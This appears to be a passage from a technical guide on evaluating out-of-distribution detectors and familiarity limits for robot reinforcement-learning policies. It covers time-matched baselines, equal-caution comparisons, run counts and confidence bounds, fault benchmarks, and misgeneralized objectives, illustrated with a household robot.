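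*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) avoids this by comparing each score after a fault with the score at the same time step of a fault-free run with the same random seed. This lowered the AUC of one detector on a simulated lunar lander from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than chance. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests fifteen detectors on six tasks. When the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the detectors appeared to detect the imaginary fault. A physical robot never repeats a run exactly, but the evaluator can compare its scores with those from the same stage of many ordinary crossings.

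The detector must also raise an alarm when the robot leaves the training distribution. If it raises none when someone carries the robot into the kitchen, the lack of alarms in the living room is only weak evidence that the robot stayed in distribution there.

It also helps to test which part of a method produces the result. Mittag and colleagues designed a detector with two networks, one predicting each step forwards and the other backwards. It had the highest average AUC of the fifteen, at 0.958. A version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version, although the backward network was the main idea of their design.

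### Comparing methods at equal caution

A robot that starts in a familiar state and never moves will pass any test of whether it stays in familiar states. The hopper in the experiments by Kang and colleagues barely moved at the strictest limit. Evaluators should therefore count unfinished runs as well as failures. Cao and Bansal report successes, failures and incomplete runs separately. They note that a failure is worse than an incomplete run because it is irreversible, while a stalled robot can still continue.

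Suppose an evaluator tests two filters on the living-room robot, each at two limits, and obtains these results:

| Filter | Actions overridden | Crossings completed | Crossings with an unfamiliar step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96% | 30% |
| A, loose limit | 5% | 94% | 20% |
| A, strict limit | 20% | 80% | 6% |
| B, loose limit | 5% | 94% | 12% |
| B, strict limit | 20% | 80% | 6% |
| Braking at random moments | 20% | 80% | 24% |

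The developer of filter A could compare A at a strict limit with B at a loose one and report that A had half as many unfamiliar crossings. But B does better when both filters override 5% of actions, and they do equally well when both override 20%. If two methods intervene in different ways, the evaluator can instead compare them at settings where they complete the same number of crossings or earn the same reward.

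The last row, random braking, is a baseline with a constant level of caution, similar to the constant that Kahn and colleagues substituted for their uncertainty score. It reduces unfamiliar crossings by 6 percentage points, a quarter of the strict filters' improvement. Only the remaining three quarters is evidence that the filters choose the right moments to intervene.

The policy has to be running during these tests. Cao and Bansal note that UNISafe had stalled in simulation but couldn't in their hardware experiments, because the arm only replayed recorded actions.

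### How many runs are enough

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Driving time at 50 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8 minutes |
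| 20 | 14% | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 1.4 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 4.2 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 42 hours |

A "failure" here can be any event the claim forbids, including a step above the limit. The evaluator must fix the number of runs in advance, because continuing after a failure until the results look good makes the stated confidence wrong. If the plan allows for one failure, a claim that the failure rate is below 1% needs 473 runs, compared with 299 if it allows none. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a sequential test for comparing policies that permits early stopping and needs up to 32% fewer trials.

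Published limits depend on the type of confidence interval used. *Physical AI* gives a success rate of at least 83.2% after 20 successes in 20 trials, so the failure rate could still be nearly 17%. It uses a two-sided interval, whereas the table above uses a one-sided limit. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests automatically generated robot policies, uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives an upper limit of 28% for an event that never occurs in ten trials.

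Rates near 50% are harder to measure. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, puts the uncertainty at about plus or minus 30 percentage points with ten runs per task and 10 points with 100 runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, also concludes that each condition needs about 100 real runs. Comparing two policies takes many runs too. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. Despite the gap of nearly 19 points, there is an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

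Runs must also be independent in the way the claim requires. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that for a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. Similarly, 300 clean crossings of one living room are weak evidence about other living rooms. Even if the 300 clean crossings are spread over 20 randomly chosen homes, the robot could still fail such a test in up to 14% of homes.

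Testing a claim about a training method requires several trained policies, because the result from a single policy may be due to chance. In a pilot with one policy and no time-matched comparison, Mittag and colleagues found that including the agent's actions raised a detector's AUC by 0.09. With ten policies per task and matched times, the gain was 0.01.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over a chosen distribution of real environments, which can vary in objects, lighting and starting positions. A 1% failure rate therefore applies only to the mix of conditions that the evaluator sampled. The framework also covers measures that range from 0 to 1, such as the share of unfamiliar steps in a crossing. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that the paper mentions, implies that 300 independent crossings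 are enough to estimate the average share to within about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence.

### Changes that avoidance cannot prevent

An avoidance method works by preferring some actions to others, so it cannot prevent a change that happens whatever the agent does. For example, if a robot's camera starts delivering images half a second late, they are late whether the robot turns, drives on or stops. For faults like this, the evaluator should test how quickly the robot detects the change and whether its fallback works.

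*OOD-RL-Bench* lists such faults. The table shows the best AUC among its eight detectors on the lunar lander, with fault-free runs matched by time.

| Fault | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 |
| A sudden shift in the range of readings | 0.997 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 |
| An engine command that sticks | 0.919 |
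| Every movement larger than normal | 0.927 |
| Larger movements after one particular action | 0.636 |
| Movements that grow gradually | 0.869 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one looks normal by itself. The figures are somewhat optimistic, since they come from one policy with 20 runs per fault, and Mittag and colleagues picked the best detector for each fault after seeing the results. The benchmark also adds the first five faults to recordings of finished runs. This is enough to test a detector, but testing the agent requires introducing the faults while the policy is running.

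*DEEDEE* (2025) lists further faults from earlier benchmarks, including sensors that shut down or lose calibration, wind, altered gravity, and noise that persists from one step to the next. A household test should add new objects, such as a rug or a glass door, and a change in friction.

The size of each change also matters. Prashant and colleagues drew altered settings at random from ranges that include the training value. The lander trained with gravity at −10, and the altered values ran from −0.1 to −12, so some "altered" runs could have been almost identical to training. They also ran 1,000 episodes without alterations. An evaluator needs such episodes to count false alarms and to test rare states in an unchanged environment.

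In their six-task study, Mittag and colleagues instead set the strength of each fault by its measured effect on the runs, before they tested any detector. At the weakest of five levels, their detector had an AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for Haider and colleagues' detector. At the upper levels, the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02, so a test with only large faults would have made the two look nearly equal.

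Because only four faults met the selection rules in all six tasks, the headline average AUC of 0.958 covers only those four. It leaves out the two hardest faults in the table, late readings and the fault tied to one action. On late readings, the same detector scored about 0.68 in the two tasks where that fault qualified.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm either. The detector took an average of 11 steps to raise an alarm across the five levels, with a limit that raised false alarms on 5% of fault-free steps. At half a second per step, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second would cover 5.5 metres before the alarm.

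All of these faults are accidental. Someone who knows how a detector works may be able to choose a harmful input that looks familiar to the detector. Tests with accidental faults don't measure resistance to such attacks, so a claim of security needs its own tests.

### Familiar but unsafe, wrong or unintended

A robot can pass all the tests so far and still do harm, because it may repeat bad behaviour in the recordings. If the driver always steered the robot over a floor lamp's cable, the robot will do the same and eventually fray the cable. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an upper bound on how well a policy can perform when it may take only actions that are dense enough in the data. The bound depends on the overall quality of the behaviour in that data.

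A region can also count as familiar when it has little data. Suppose the limit is 20 recorded moves and the gap beside the fireplace has 25, none of which ended in a bump. The gap counts as familiar, but by the formula above, the chance of a bump per move could still be 11%, so a model that predicts no bumps there may be wrong.

Good data can also teach the wrong objective. The driver always delivered the slippers to the far door, where the charging dock happened to be, and the policy learned to drive to the dock. If the owner moves the dock to the near door, the robot takes the slippers there, over carpet that the driver crossed hundreds of times. The dock's new location is unfamiliar, but a score based on the robot's position, heading and speed does not include it.

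Developers have three main ways to address these problems. The first is to remove the cable crossings from the data, but a reviewer has to recognise the hazard first, and the removal leaves a gap in the robot's map of familiar places. The second is to add safety constraints that don't depend on familiarity, such as a sensor that stops the wheels at the top of a staircase. These also work where there is little data, but only against hazards that somebody anticipated. Neither method corrects a wrong objective. The third does, by making new recordings with the dock in several places.

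The third reply is to collect new data under controlled conditions, such as by having a person drive the robot slowly through the new area with a stop switch in hand. This widens the distribution, but the developer then has to retrain the model, reset the limit and repeat the tests. If the developer adds 10,000 kitchen moves to the 10,000 from the living room, a living-room move that the driver made 30 times drops from 0.3% of the data to 0.15%. It would then fall below the old limit of 0.2%, although nothing in the living room has changed.

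### Tasks that need unfamiliar states

Some tasks can't be solved within the training distribution. If the owner wants a toy from under the radiator, where nobody has driven the robot, a working limit stops the robot from fetching it, so success would be evidence that the limit had failed. The simulated cheetah that learned to jump also had to go beyond its training data.

The evaluator should check whether any route to the goal stays within the training distribution before counting a refusal as a fault. If none does, the developer must either drop the task or collect data for it. Loosening the limit until the robot succeeds would let it leave the distribution, which the claim says it doesn't do.

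### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The method's own score stays low, but the second detector often raises alarms | The method's score misses some unfamiliar states, or the planner exploits its errors | Compare predicted and actual outcomes at the disputed steps |
| Alarms come at the same stage of every run | The score changes with time | Compare with fault-free runs at the same stage |
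| The robot stops or takes long detours | The limit is too strict, or the goal has no familiar route | Look for a familiar route, then loosen the limit in a simulator |
| A method loses its advantage at equal intervention | It was only more cautious | Add random braking at the same rate |
| A filter works in replays but stalls in use | Replayed actions don't react to interventions | Repeat the test with the policy running |
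| Predictions suddenly fail in a familiar room | The floor, the load or a sensor has changed | Repeat a standard move and compare it with old logs |
| The robot collides while both detectors stay silent | The data contain bad behaviour or are thin there | Find and count the nearest recorded moves |
| The robot reliably goes to the wrong place | It learned the wrong objective | Separate cues that always occurred together in the data |
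| Tests are clean, but the robot fails in new homes | The tests covered too few homes | Count homes instead of crossings |
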